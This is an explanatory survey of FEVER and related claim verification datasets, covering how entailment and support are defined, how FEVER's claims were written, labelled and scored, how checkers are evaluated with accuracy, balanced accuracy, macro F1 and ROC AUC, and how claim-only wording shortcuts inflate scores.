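# FEVER and other claim verification datasets as tests of whether generated text is supported by its source

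## What it means for a source to support a claim, and how checkers and generators are tested

A claim verification dataset is a collection of short statements, each paired with a text and a label that records whether the text supports the statement. The best known is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), in which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) presented 185,445 claims that human annotators had checked against the introductions of Wikipedia articles. Researchers first built such datasets for automated fact-checking. They now also use them to test programs that check the output of language models, because a model that summarises a report or answers a question from a document often adds things the document does not contain. These datasets test the checking program directly, so a good result is only indirect evidence about what a language model writes.

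Papers in this field use several words for the same thing, so this section defines its terms. A claim is the short statement being checked, written by a person or a model. The source, or grounding document, is the text the claim is checked against, and the evidence is the sentences in the source that show whether it supports the claim. A checker is a model that takes a source and a claim and returns a label or a score. A generator is a model whose writing is being tested.

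### Support as entailment

Whether a claim is supported depends on the source it is checked against. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) uses a Wikipedia passage about the musician George Harrison. Suppose the source is one sentence from that passage, lightly reworded: "George Harrison's debut solo album was Wonderwall Music, released in November 1968." Under FEVER's three labels, the claim "George Harrison put out a solo album in the 1960s" is Supported, and "Wonderwall Music came out in 1970" is Refuted. The claim "George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles" is true, but its label is NotEnoughInfo because the sentence gives no evidence for or against it. If the source is the whole passage, which mentions his role in the band, the same claim becomes Supported.

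The relation between a source and a claim it supports is called entailment. The usual definition comes from the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reprints the original guidelines, under which a text entails a hypothesis if "typically, a human reading t would infer that h is most likely true". The whole hypothesis has to follow from the text, so one unsupported detail is enough to rule out entailment, but the inference can be very probable rather than certain.

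Textual entailment differs from logical consequence. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, points out that a self-contradictory text logically implies every statement, while "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically imply "There are Algerians in France", since Paris could come to belong to another country. Ordinary readers correctly infer the statement about France and do not infer arbitrary statements from a contradiction. The paper also objects to the standard definition of textual entailment, which counts whatever readers would typically infer. A reader of "All your base are belong to us" will infer that its author is not a native speaker of English, but the content of the sentence does not support that. The paper would count only what a reader "would be justified in inferring" from the proposition the text expresses. This change matters for labelling instructions,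 because under the older wording a mistake that most readers make would count as entailment.

Datasets differ most in how much outside knowledge a reader may use. The 2005 guidelines allow common knowledge, such as the fact that a country's president is also a citizen of it. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators not to use world knowledge. For example, they wanted the claim "Shakira is Canadian" labelled NotEnoughInfo when the evidence was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Under a rule that accepts very probable inferences, the label would more naturally be Refuted.

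Rashkin and colleagues propose a test that is easier to give an annotator, called "attributable to identified sources". The annotator first works out what the sentence means in its context. In a conversation about Harrison's album, "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when Wonderwall Music was released". The sentence passes if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s", where P is the cited passage and s is the expanded sentence. This example passes because the hearer can calculate Harrison's age from the date of birth and month of release given in the passage. The phrase "according to" keeps the hearer's own beliefs out of the judgment, so someone who knows the earth is round can still agree that it is flat according to a pamphlet.

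The test does not settle how much background knowledge to assume. In another of their examples, the source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films are the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the generic hearer is an idealisation, and real judgements come from raters who differ in what they know and in how strictly they apply the test.

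### Three labels or two

Many later datasets keep only two labels, supported and unsupported, and count both Refuted and NotEnoughInfo as unsupported. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of eleven datasets for comparing checkers, treats FEVER's claims this way. *MiniCheck* (2024) does the same with the entailment data it uses to train its checkers. Its test collection, LLM-AggreFact, has no separate label for contradictions, which are rare there. Using two labels makes datasets with different label sets comparable, and two are enough for someone who only wants to filter out bad text.

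The 2008 entailment challenge gives some idea of what is lost by merging "contradiction" and "unknown", because the organisers scored the same answers with and without the merger. Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, used 1,000 pairs of texts, of which 50% were entailment, 35% unknown and 15% contradiction. The best three-label run had an accuracy of 0.685, which rose to 0.72 after the merger. The difference is 35 pairs on which the system correctly denied entailment but confused contradiction with unknown. A much weaker run rose from 0.309 to 0.531. The average over all three-label runs was 0.51, and answering "entailment" every time would have scored 0.50.

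Confusing refuted claims with undecided ones matters to a user because they need different repairs. A refuted claim contradicts the source, while an undecided claim may well be true and may need a better source. Two labels also handle nearly correct claims poorly. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in answers from search-based models, scores each answer sentence on five levels, partly to catch sentences that repeat the source's content but omit a critical qualifier.

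A third label also doesn't always mean the same thing. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses the verdicts Support, Refute and Uncertain, but Refute includes cases with a substantive absence of evidence, and Uncertain applies only when the evidence bears on the claim but doesn't settle it. Many claims that FEVER's annotators would mark NotEnoughInfo count as refuted under this scheme.

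### Faithfulness and factuality

Generated text is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is right. It is factual if it agrees with the world, or with a reference such as Wikipedia that stands in for the world. The claim that Harrison was the Beatles' lead guitarist is factual, but a summary of the single sentence about his album would be unfaithful if it included that claim. If the sentence misprinted the year as 1986, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false, and correcting the year would make the summary unfaithful.

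*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) identifies when the two criteria lead to different labels as annotators compare an answer with a short reference answer. The criteria agree on an answer that is simply correct, contradicts the reference, or adds a false detail, but they disagree on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference. A labeller who applies the faithfulness criterion will call that added detail a hallucination, the field's usual word for unsupported content in generated text.

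Researchers disagree about whether such additions are faults. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a news article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London that does not mention the year of the election. One model's summary correctly gave it as 2016. They hold that such additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. *TRUE* is stricter and counts any addition as inconsistent, on the ground that truth about the "real world" depends on who is judging. For testing whether a source supports a text, the strict rule seems better because an annotator can apply it without looking anything up, although it penalises a generator for details that readers may want. *TRUE* also uses "factual", "faithful", "grounded" and "consistent" interchangeably, so its "factual consistency" means faithfulness to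 the source.

### Scoring a checker and scoring a generator

Researchers use labelled claims to test both checkers and generators. They score a checker by running it on claims that people have labelled and counting how often it agrees with the labels. They score a generator by having it write something and using a checker to measure how much of the output the source supports. In this second test, the labelled claims serve only as the reason for trusting the checker or as prompts for the generator to continue.

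FEVER tests checkers, using claims that people wrote by restating and altering sentences from Wikipedia. A language model that labels 90% of these claims correctly has shown that it can compare a claim with evidence, but the score doesn't measure how faithful the model's own summaries are.

FACTS Grounding (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) is a test of the second kind. Human raters wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), with an instruction to answer from the document alone, and judge models decide whether each long answer does so. The result depends on the judge as well as the generator. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a service that generates answers from Reddit discussions, shows how much the choice of judge can affect the result. The MiniCheck checker marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, a language model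 acting as judge marked 11.0%, and only 8.7% were marked by both. Comparisons held up better than absolute rates, since finance had the most unsupported claims under either checker. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a checker's score on one benchmark applies to that pairing and does not by itself carry over to other benchmarks.

To build a summarisation benchmark, researchers collect documents, have several models summarise each one, and ask annotators to mark whatever in a summary the document does not support. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four by models and one by the journalist, and had three annotators judge every pair. The best model's summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time. The rate for the journalists' summaries was only 23.1%, because these were the articles' opening sentences, which often contain true information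 that the rest of the article lacks.

The annotated pairs can also be used to test checkers, and *TRUE* includes them for that purpose, though it labels some of them differently. Maynez and colleagues called a summary unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked the same word, which leaves about 23% of the 2,500 summaries faithful. *TRUE* uses a majority vote, which leaves 10.2% faithful.

### Accuracy and its alternatives

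Accuracy, the share of claims that a checker labels correctly, can be very misleading when the labels are this unbalanced. Suppose the source supports 90 out of 100 claims. A checker that accepts 81 of the supported claims and rejects 6 of the 10 unsupported ones has an accuracy of 87%. A checker that accepts every claim without reading it has an accuracy of 90%.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted (of 90) | Unsupported claims rejected (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
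|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the source | 81 | 6 | 87% | 75% | 0.70 |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 0.47 |

The checker that always gives the same answer has higher accuracy than the one that reads the source. *MiniCheck* instead uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. The checker that reads the source accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 60% of unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. A checker that always gives the same answer gets exactly 50%, whatever the mix of supported and unsupported claims.

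Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) prefer macro F1 in *Verifying the Verifiers*. This measure also reflects how often each verdict is right. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the checker's uses of the label that are right) and recall (the share of claims deserving the label that get it). Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 values. The checker in the table says "unsupported" 15 times and is right 6 times, so precision is 0.40, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.48. For "supported" F1 is 0.93, and the average is 0.70. Unlike balanced accuracy, macro F1 depends on the mix of labels. If there were 90 unsupported claims instead of 10 and the checker still caught 60% of them, its balanced accuracy would stay at 75%, but its macro F1 would rise to 0.74 and its accuracy would fall to 75%.

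*CoVer* (2026) reports that a rule using only metadata reaches 81.5% accuracy on a test of claims with conflicting evidence. The rule's balanced accuracy is 50.0% and its macro F1 is 0.449, the same as if it gave every claim the more common label.

All of these measures require a yes or no for each claim, but most checkers produce a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim counts as supported. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the share of unsupported claims that the checker catches against the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn supported claim scores higher than a randomly drawn unsupported one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that the checker ranks every supported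 claim above every unsupported one, and random scores would give 0.5.

*TRUE* reports ROC AUC for each checker and dataset. A checker that ranks claims well can get a high ROC AUC even if all its scores fall on one side of the threshold used in practice. LLM-AggreFact's main results avoid this problem because they fix the threshold at the midpoint of each checker's score range for every dataset. FEVER's own measure is accuracy, with the added requirement of finding the right evidence. Accuracy is less misleading there than in the table above because the test set has 3,333 claims for each of the three labels, so blind guessing gets only about a third of them right.

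## FEVER: how its claims were written, labelled and scored

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER in two stages. Annotators first wrote claims from single Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, sometimes making them false. Other annotators, who had not seen the original sentence, then looked for evidence in Wikipedia and chose a label. The label therefore depended on what they could find in Wikipedia rather than on what the claim's writer had intended. The team had 50 members, all native speakers of US English, and 25 of them only wrote claims.

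### From a Wikipedia sentence to a claim

Thorne and colleagues sampled the sentences from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They used the introductions of about 50,000 pages, made up of 5,000 heavily visited pages and the pages those link to.

One of these sentences lists the six countries that border India. The annotator who received it had to write claims about India, each stating a single fact. A claim that only paraphrased the sentence would be too easy to check, so the annotator also got a "dictionary" with the first sentence of every page linked from it. The entry for China described it as the country with the most people. Combining the two sentences gives one of the claims in the dataset, that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country. Annotators could not use any other knowledge while writing these claims, because Wikipedia might contain no evidence for the result.

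Annotators then altered, or "mutated", the claims in six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with mutations of the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK". The last column below shows what a reader could conclude about each mutation from the original claim alone.

| Mutation | Example | If Obama toured the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | True |
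| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before | False |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France | Undecided |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | Undecided |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London | Undecided |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU | True (the UK was still a member in 2017) |

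The type of mutation doesn't determine the final label, because the second annotator could use evidence from any page. For example, an annotator who found a sentence about Obama's trip to France would mark a claim that he visited France as Supported.

Negation caused the most trouble because most annotators in trials did little more than add "not" to the original claim. Thorne and colleagues therefore redesigned the interface to highlight any mutation containing that word. If "not" appears mostly in false claims, a model can guess the label from the claim's wording without reading any evidence.

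The finished claims are short, averaging 9.4 tokens. They are self-contained because writers were instructed to name the subject instead of using a pronoun and to avoid hedges such as "might be".

### Choosing a label and recording the evidence

The annotator labelling a claim saw the introduction of the main page, could open the introductions of pages linked from it, and could add any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address. Annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. To label a claim Supported or Refuted, they had to select sentences that would justify the label to someone who had read nothing else.

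About 17% of FEVER claims need more than one sentence as evidence, and for about 12% the sentences come from more than one page. For example, one claim says the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the US. To support it, the annotator needed a sentence from the page on the Los Angeles riots, which places them in Los Angeles County, and another from the page on the county, which gives its rank by population. Neither sentence is enough alone, so together they form one evidence set. A claim can also have several evidence sets, each sufficient by itself.

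Because it was difficult to decide when evidence was sufficient, Thorne and colleagues asked FEVER's annotators to err on the side of caution. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer is not enough to refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", but one reporting that Canada had refused her citizenship would be. When Thorne and colleagues checked a sample of the annotations, the problem was usually a correct label with too little evidence.

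The annotators worked out similar rules for other common cases. An article that introduces someone as an actor doesn't refute the claim that they are a lawyer, because people can have two jobs. Annotators could refute a claim that an actor appeared in a film only if the actor was born after its release or made their debut some years later. But a person has only one place of birth, so a sentence naming a different one is enough to label the claim Refuted.

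These rules draw on knowledge about the world, even though the guidelines told annotators not to use their own. An annotator has to know, for example, that a person can have two citizenships but only one birthplace. In practice the annotators worked from agreed assumptions, and a checker without them may label a borderline claim differently for reasons that have little to do with reading comprehension. Such assumptions matter more for deciding whether a source contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it than for deciding whether it supports the claim.

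### The size of the dataset and the quality of its labels

FEVER divides its 185,445 claims into separate sets for training and testing. All claims written from a given page are in the same set, so a model can't learn from training claims about the pages used in the test.

| Set | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
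| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Reserved for a shared task | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

Supported claims make up 55% of the training set but only a third of each of the other sets. A model that relied too heavily on the training proportions would choose Supported too often on the test set.

Thorne and colleagues checked the annotations in three ways. For the first, five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.6841, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. An earlier entailment dataset had reached 0.7, but its annotators were given the evidence with the claim and did not have to find it.

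For the second check, expert "super-annotators" took 1% of the claims and searched the whole of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Measured against their selection, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, so nearly everything they selected was good evidence, but they missed more than a quarter of what the super-annotators found. Many of the misses were harmless. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", the super-annotator added 34 sentences, mostly from lists of films he had appeared in.

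The FEVER researchers checked 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% of them correct in both label and evidence. Four had the wrong label. About 3% were badly written claims that should not have been in the dataset, and most of the other faulty examples had insufficient evidence.

The label is therefore much more reliable than the list of evidence sentences. But four wrong labels out of 227 may understate the error rate for NotEnoughInfo, because to confirm that label a reader would have to establish that no page in Wikipedia settles the claim, which is much harder than confirming that a selected sentence does.

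### Scoring the label and the evidence together

A system officially earns one point for a claim if its label is correct and its submitted sentences include at least one complete evidence set. For the Rodney King claim, a system that answers Supported but submits only the sentence about the riots gets no point. A correct NotEnoughInfo answer needs no evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, call the resulting percentage the FEVER score and note that answering NotEnoughInfo every time earns 33.33%.

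A system may submit up to five evidence sentences per claim, and irrelevant ones do not lower its FEVER score as long as a complete set of evidence is among them. This favours systems that submit all five. In the 2018 competition, the team Papelo had an evidence precision of 92.18%, a recall of 50.02% and a FEVER score of 57.36%. The UCL Machine Reading Group had a precision of only 22.16% but a recall of 82.84%, and its FEVER score was 62.52%. A reader checking the answers would probably have preferred Papelo's evidence. UCL's higher label accuracy, 67.62% against Papelo's 61.08%, explains part of the difference in FEVER score.

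The combined score can also rise when no label changes. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested this by storing a model's labels and swapping the evidence submitted with them. On 2,000 FEVER claims, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 45.17% with evidence from a keyword search. With the same labels but sentences from a better ranking method, the score rose to 47.04%. When the model also read the better-ranked sentences before answering, it reached 48.55%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from changing the submitted evidence alone.

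The effect was larger on FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that adds tables to the evidence. A new retrieval system raised the combined score of four trained checkers on FEVEROUS by an average of 9.61 points, but their label accuracy by only 1.96. Label accuracy is the more relevant measure for testing whether a model can judge support.

The FEVER score is too low for some answers because the annotators missed some evidence. A system gets no credit if it labels a claim correctly but supports the label with a valid sentence that the annotators overlooked. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 claims that their baseline system got wrong under the official rule, and found that the system had retrieved new evidence for 210 of them. The loss is smaller than the annotators' recall of 72.36% might suggest, because a system needs only one complete set of evidence and can submit five sentences.

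If a claim is labelled NotEnoughInfo but Wikipedia does settle it, a system that finds the evidence is marked wrong, while one that misses it is marked right. After the 2018 competition, volunteers reviewed 618 claims that at least one system had got wrong. Thorne and colleagues report that 87 of them had been labelled NotEnoughInfo but turned out to be supported (44) or refuted (43). Only three claims labelled Supported or Refuted had the wrong label. The volunteers also found 308 new evidence sets for claims that already had some. These counts overstate the dataset's overall error rate, because the organisers chose claims that many systems had missed.

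### The 2018 baseline

Thorne and colleagues published a simple system with the dataset. It retrieved the five Wikipedia pages whose wording was most similar to the claim, picked the five most similar sentences from those pages, and passed them to an entailment model that chose the label. Its labels were correct for 50.91% of test claims. With the evidence requirement, it scored 31.87%, which is lower than a system would score by answering NotEnoughInfo to every claim.

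To find out which step was at fault, the FEVER paper replaced parts of the system with an "oracle" that never makes a mistake. Suppose a perfect classifier correctly labels every NotEnoughInfo claim, and every other claim whose necessary pages were retrieved. On the development set, the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that needed it. Claims that need evidence make up two thirds of the set, so the highest possible score at that point was 33.33 + (2/3 × 55.30) = 70.20%. After the system had cut the pages down to five sentences, complete evidence remained for 44.22% of these claims, and the highest possible score fell to 62.81%.

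The system's actual score on the development set was 32.57%. By this count, it lost about 30 points because it did not find the right pages, 7 because it picked the wrong sentences from them, and another 30 because the entailment model chose the wrong label. The paper calls selecting evidence sentences the hardest part of the task, which fits these numbers only if selection includes finding the pages.

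In the opposite experiment, the 2018 entailment model received the evidence sentences the annotators had selected, and its accuracy was 80.82%. It did far worse in the full system, partly because most of the sentences it received there were irrelevant. When Thorne and colleagues gave it the complete introductions of the correct pages, which included the evidence, the extra text lowered its accuracy to 63.68%.

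### FEVER with the evidence supplied

Someone checking a summary against a document already has the document, so the useful part of FEVER is the last step, in which a checker judges a claim against a given text. Researchers can use FEVER to test this step alone by supplying the annotated evidence with each claim and scoring only the label.

Evidence sentences often depend on their page for meaning. In the guidelines, for example, the evidence that Samuel L. Jackson was in the third *Die Hard* film is a sentence that begins with "He". The labellers could use the page title to work out whom a pronoun referred to, but the dataset doesn't record when they did so, so a fair version of the test has to include the page titles.

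The NotEnoughInfo claims are a bigger problem because the annotators recorded no evidence for them, so whoever builds the test has to choose a text for the checker to read. Thorne and colleagues had to do the same when training their entailment model. They compared taking a sentence from the page most similar to the claim with taking a random sentence from all of Wikipedia.

| Source of the sentence for NotEnoughInfo | Accuracy with annotated evidence | Label accuracy in the full system | Score with evidence required |
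|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |
| Random page | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |

Training on random sentences for NotEnoughInfo gave the better result when the evidence was supplied but the worse one in the full system. A random sentence usually has nothing to do with the claim, so a model can recognise NotEnoughInfo because the subjects don't match. The full system retrieves sentences that are nearly always about the right subject, even when they don't settle the claim, and the model trained on random sentences mistook many of them for support or refutation.

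The choice matters for testing generated text because when a language model adds an unsupported detail to a summary, the detail is normally about the same people and events as the source. It therefore resembles a NotEnoughInfo claim paired with a closely related sentence. Leaving out the NotEnoughInfo claims would avoid the difficulty, but the only unsupported claims left in the test would be outright contradictions, which are rare in collections of model-written claims such as LLM-AggreFact.

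A high score on FEVER with supplied evidence means little unless we know how the evidence for NotEnoughInfo claims was chosen. Alege (2026), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, reports 99.7% on 1,800 FEVER claims for a trained system that combines several pieces of evidence, while two general language models scored 44% and 62%. The paper's example of a NotEnoughInfo pair matches the claim that South Korea has a highly educated white-collar workforce with a sentence about the country's population density. If many of the pairs are like this one, a system trained on them can learn to recognise irrelevant evidence without ever having to judge evidence that comes close to settling the claim but doesn't. The 99.7% does not show how well the system would perform on the original FEVER task.

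An experiment by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), reported in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, suggests that near misses are still difficult. They ran an open model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims, 100 from FEVER and the rest from two other datasets. In one condition, the system searched only passages that annotators had used as evidence, about 50 for the Wikipedia claims. In the other, it searched the full collections, which for Wikipedia meant some twenty million passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections, depending on the dataset, and for the Wikipedia claims the loss was in those labelled NotEnoughInfo.

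The explanation may be the same as for the random sentences in 2018. For a claim without evidence, a store of 50 passages contains mostly text about other subjects, whereas all of Wikipedia contains plenty of closely related text. The larger search may also have sometimes found real evidence that the annotators had missed, which would mean that some of the model's answers counted as errors were correct. Only a manual check of the retrieved passages would distinguish between these explanations.

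The small stores also revealed failures unrelated to search. Across the three datasets, the system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It did not reach a definite verdict on 15 of those 33, and an automatic consistency check overturned its definite verdict on the other 18.

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. In its reasoning, a model correctly classed the claim as refuted, based on a sentence stating that the holiday honours these contributions, but it output "supported" as its verdict. A consistency check then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A low FEVER score can therefore result from a faulty output format or an over-strict rule, even when the model's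 reasoning about the evidence is correct.

### The 2018 shared task and later results

The first public competition on FEVER took place in July 2018 and used the 19,998 reserved claims, whose labels the organisers kept secret. Twenty-three teams took part, and the best, UNC-NLP, had a FEVER score of 64.21% and a label accuracy of 68.21%. Most teams kept the baseline's three steps and improved the search, for example by looking for page titles that matched names in the claim. UNC-NLP also used page view counts to rank candidate pages.

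The baseline scored 27.45% on this set, and Thorne and colleagues report that 19 teams beat it. Four of those teams scored below 33.33%, which is what a system would score by always answering NotEnoughInfo.

By 2023 the best FEVER score had risen by more than 13 points. *BEVERS* (2023) describes a system with the same three steps, each carefully tuned, that reached a FEVER score of 77.70% and a label accuracy of 80.24%, both the highest of any system at the time. The two numbers differ by only 2.5 points, compared with 19 for the 2018 baseline on its test set. *BEVERS* also reports an evidence recall of 94.41%. With that recall, a perfect classifier would score about 96%, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong label.

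Performance depends partly on the dataset. *CFEVER* (2024), which applies the same kind of task to claims in Chinese, finds that the *BEVERS* system's label accuracy drops to 69.73% on its dataset.

*Unsupervised Pretraining for Fact Verification by Language Model Distillation* (Bazaga, Liò and Micklem, 2023) reports a higher FEVER result, with a label accuracy of 89.48% and a FEVER score of 86.15%. Its method matches claims with entries in a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object. FEVER's own evidence consists of Wikipedia sentences, so the FEVER score in particular is hard to compare with the 77.70% of *BEVERS*.

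The results from 2026 are much lower, but they measure something different. Chen and Li gave FEVER claims and retrieved sentences to two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without training either on the dataset. Label accuracy was between 48% and 60%, and the score with evidence was between 35% and 49%, depending on the model, the ranking method and the amount of text. Even with perfect labels, the score with evidence would have been only 65% to 70% using the same retrieved sentences. Giving the models up to 2,048 tokens of evidence instead of 256 lowered both models' scores slightly.

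Chen and Li also ran a small control, drawn from 64 claims, in which the models received complete annotated evidence wherever it existed and fitted. Qwen was right 78.8% of the time and Llama 44.2%. Llama's score probably reflects the answer format as much as its reading. When Chen and Li changed which letter stood for which label, Llama's answers stayed the same only 52.7% of the time, against 84.8% for Qwen. These are small models by 2026 standards, and neither their scores nor those of Pavlíček and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model show what the strongest current models could do.

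The shared task of the eighth FEVER workshop used a different dataset, AVeriTeC, in which systems check real-world claims against web pages. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes the winning system, which scored 0.33. This score is not on the same scale as scores on the original FEVER dataset.

How much room is left for improvement on FEVER depends on how many of its labels are wrong. The label accuracies from 2023 are between 10 and 20 points short of a perfect score. When the dataset's creators checked 227 examples, they found wrong labels in just under 2%, which would put the practical ceiling at about 98%. Volunteers who reviewed 618 labels after the shared task overturned 90 of them, or 15%. That sample favoured claims that many systems had missed, so 15% is better read as an upper limit, and the organisers planned to correct the cases it found. If the ceiling is between 85% and 98%, the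 89.48% reported by Bazaga and colleagues could already be close to the highest score possible. Further gains of a few points on the full test would then be weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

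## Getting FEVER labels right without reading the evidence

A checker can label a FEVER claim correctly without comparing it with the evidence. It may have learned that certain words usually go with a certain label, which is called a claim-only shortcut. It may also have learned during training whether the claim is true. Either way, its score overstates how well it judges whether evidence supports a claim, and it will probably do worse on a summary of a document it hasn't seen.

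### What the wording of a claim gives away

Researchers measure the shortcut by training a checker on claims and labels without the evidence. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) did this with BERT, an early language model that can be trained further to classify text. BERT labelled 61.7% of FEVER's development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the classifier from the leading system in the 2018 shared task, was given the evidence and labelled 69.7% correctly.

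Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, ran the same comparison with RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type.

| Labels in the test | Claim alone | Claim and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, Refuted, NotEnoughInfo | 61.50% | 88.93% |
| Supported, Refuted | 79.09% | 92.24% |

The second row uses a version of FEVER that leaves out the NotEnoughInfo claims instead of merging them with the refuted ones, so guessing would get about half the labels right. A checker that reads only the claim could score 29 points higher, almost 80%, and reading the evidence as well would add only another 13 points.

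The shortcut comes from the way annotators mutated the claims. Schuster and colleagues looked for two-word phrases that go with one label, ranking them by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Here p(l | w) is the share of a phrase's occurrences that have label l, and p(l) is the label's overall share. Their ratio is high for any phrase that is strongly associated with the label, even one that occurs only twice. Multiplying by p(w, l), the frequency of the phrase and label together, moves such rare phrases down the list. Most of the top phrases for Refuted are negations.

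| Phrase in the claim | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| incapable (of) being | 89% | 96% |

About 20% of training claims are Refuted, so a claim containing any of these phrases is at least four times as likely as average to have that label. Four of the five phrases don't contain the word "not", which FEVER's annotation interface highlighted to discourage simple negation. The highlighting may have led some annotators to negate claims in other ways.

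Clues to the other labels are weaker. For example, 90% of the training claims containing "least one" (as in "at least one") are Supported, but only 77% of those in the development set are. Schuster and colleagues estimate that certain phrases could reveal the label of about a third of the Refuted claims, a third of the Supported ones and 16% of the NotEnoughInfo ones.

BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so some of its 61.7% accuracy could come from knowing the facts. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. From the claims alone, it scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones. The random version had no outside knowledge but still scored 21 points above guessing, so the wording of the claims explains most of the effect, at least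 for that classifier.

*FEVEROUS* (2021) tests its own dataset for the same fault and reports that a claim-only model reached an accuracy of 0.58, against 0.56 for always choosing the most common label. That gap is much smaller than FEVER's, where the figures were 0.62 and 0.33, but the comparison makes FEVEROUS look somewhat better than it is. When one label covers 56% of the claims, a model can learn a good deal about the others and still gain little accuracy over always choosing that label.

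### Turning one pair into four

A high claim-only score shows that the shortcut exists, but not that a checker will use it when it also has the evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested this with a "symmetric" set of claims, in which a claim's wording does not help predict its label.

They started with a FEVER pair, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence that describes him as one. They then wrote a new claim and evidence sentence that have the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact, in this case that Roth is American. Finally, they swapped the evidence between the two pairs, which reverses the label.

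| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Roth is English (original) | Roth is English (original) | Supported |
| Roth is American (new) | Roth is American (new) | Supported |
| Roth is English (original) | Roth is American (new) | Refuted |
| Roth is American (new) | Roth is English (original) | Refuted |

Each claim now appears once with each label, and so does each evidence sentence. A checker that uses only the claim gets exactly two of the four pairs right. A checker that relies on the memorised fact that Roth is English also gets two right, so the test detects reliance on memorised knowledge too.

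The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. However, the Roth example is doubtful under FEVER's guidelines. Roth could be both English and American, just as Shakira could hold two citizenships, so the two swapped pairs should be labelled NotEnoughInfo.

Schuster and colleagues tested three checkers trained on FEVER and scored them only on the three new pairs in each group of four. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) later used the same test to compare ways of removing the shortcut. The development scores below cover only Supported and Refuted claims.

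| Checker and training method | FEVER development set | Symmetric test |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN, standard | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM, standard | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| ESIM, reweighted claims | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT, standard (Schuster and colleagues) | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| BERT, reweighted claims | 84.6% | 61.6% |
| BERT, standard (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| BERT, debiased focal loss | 83.1% | 64.0% |
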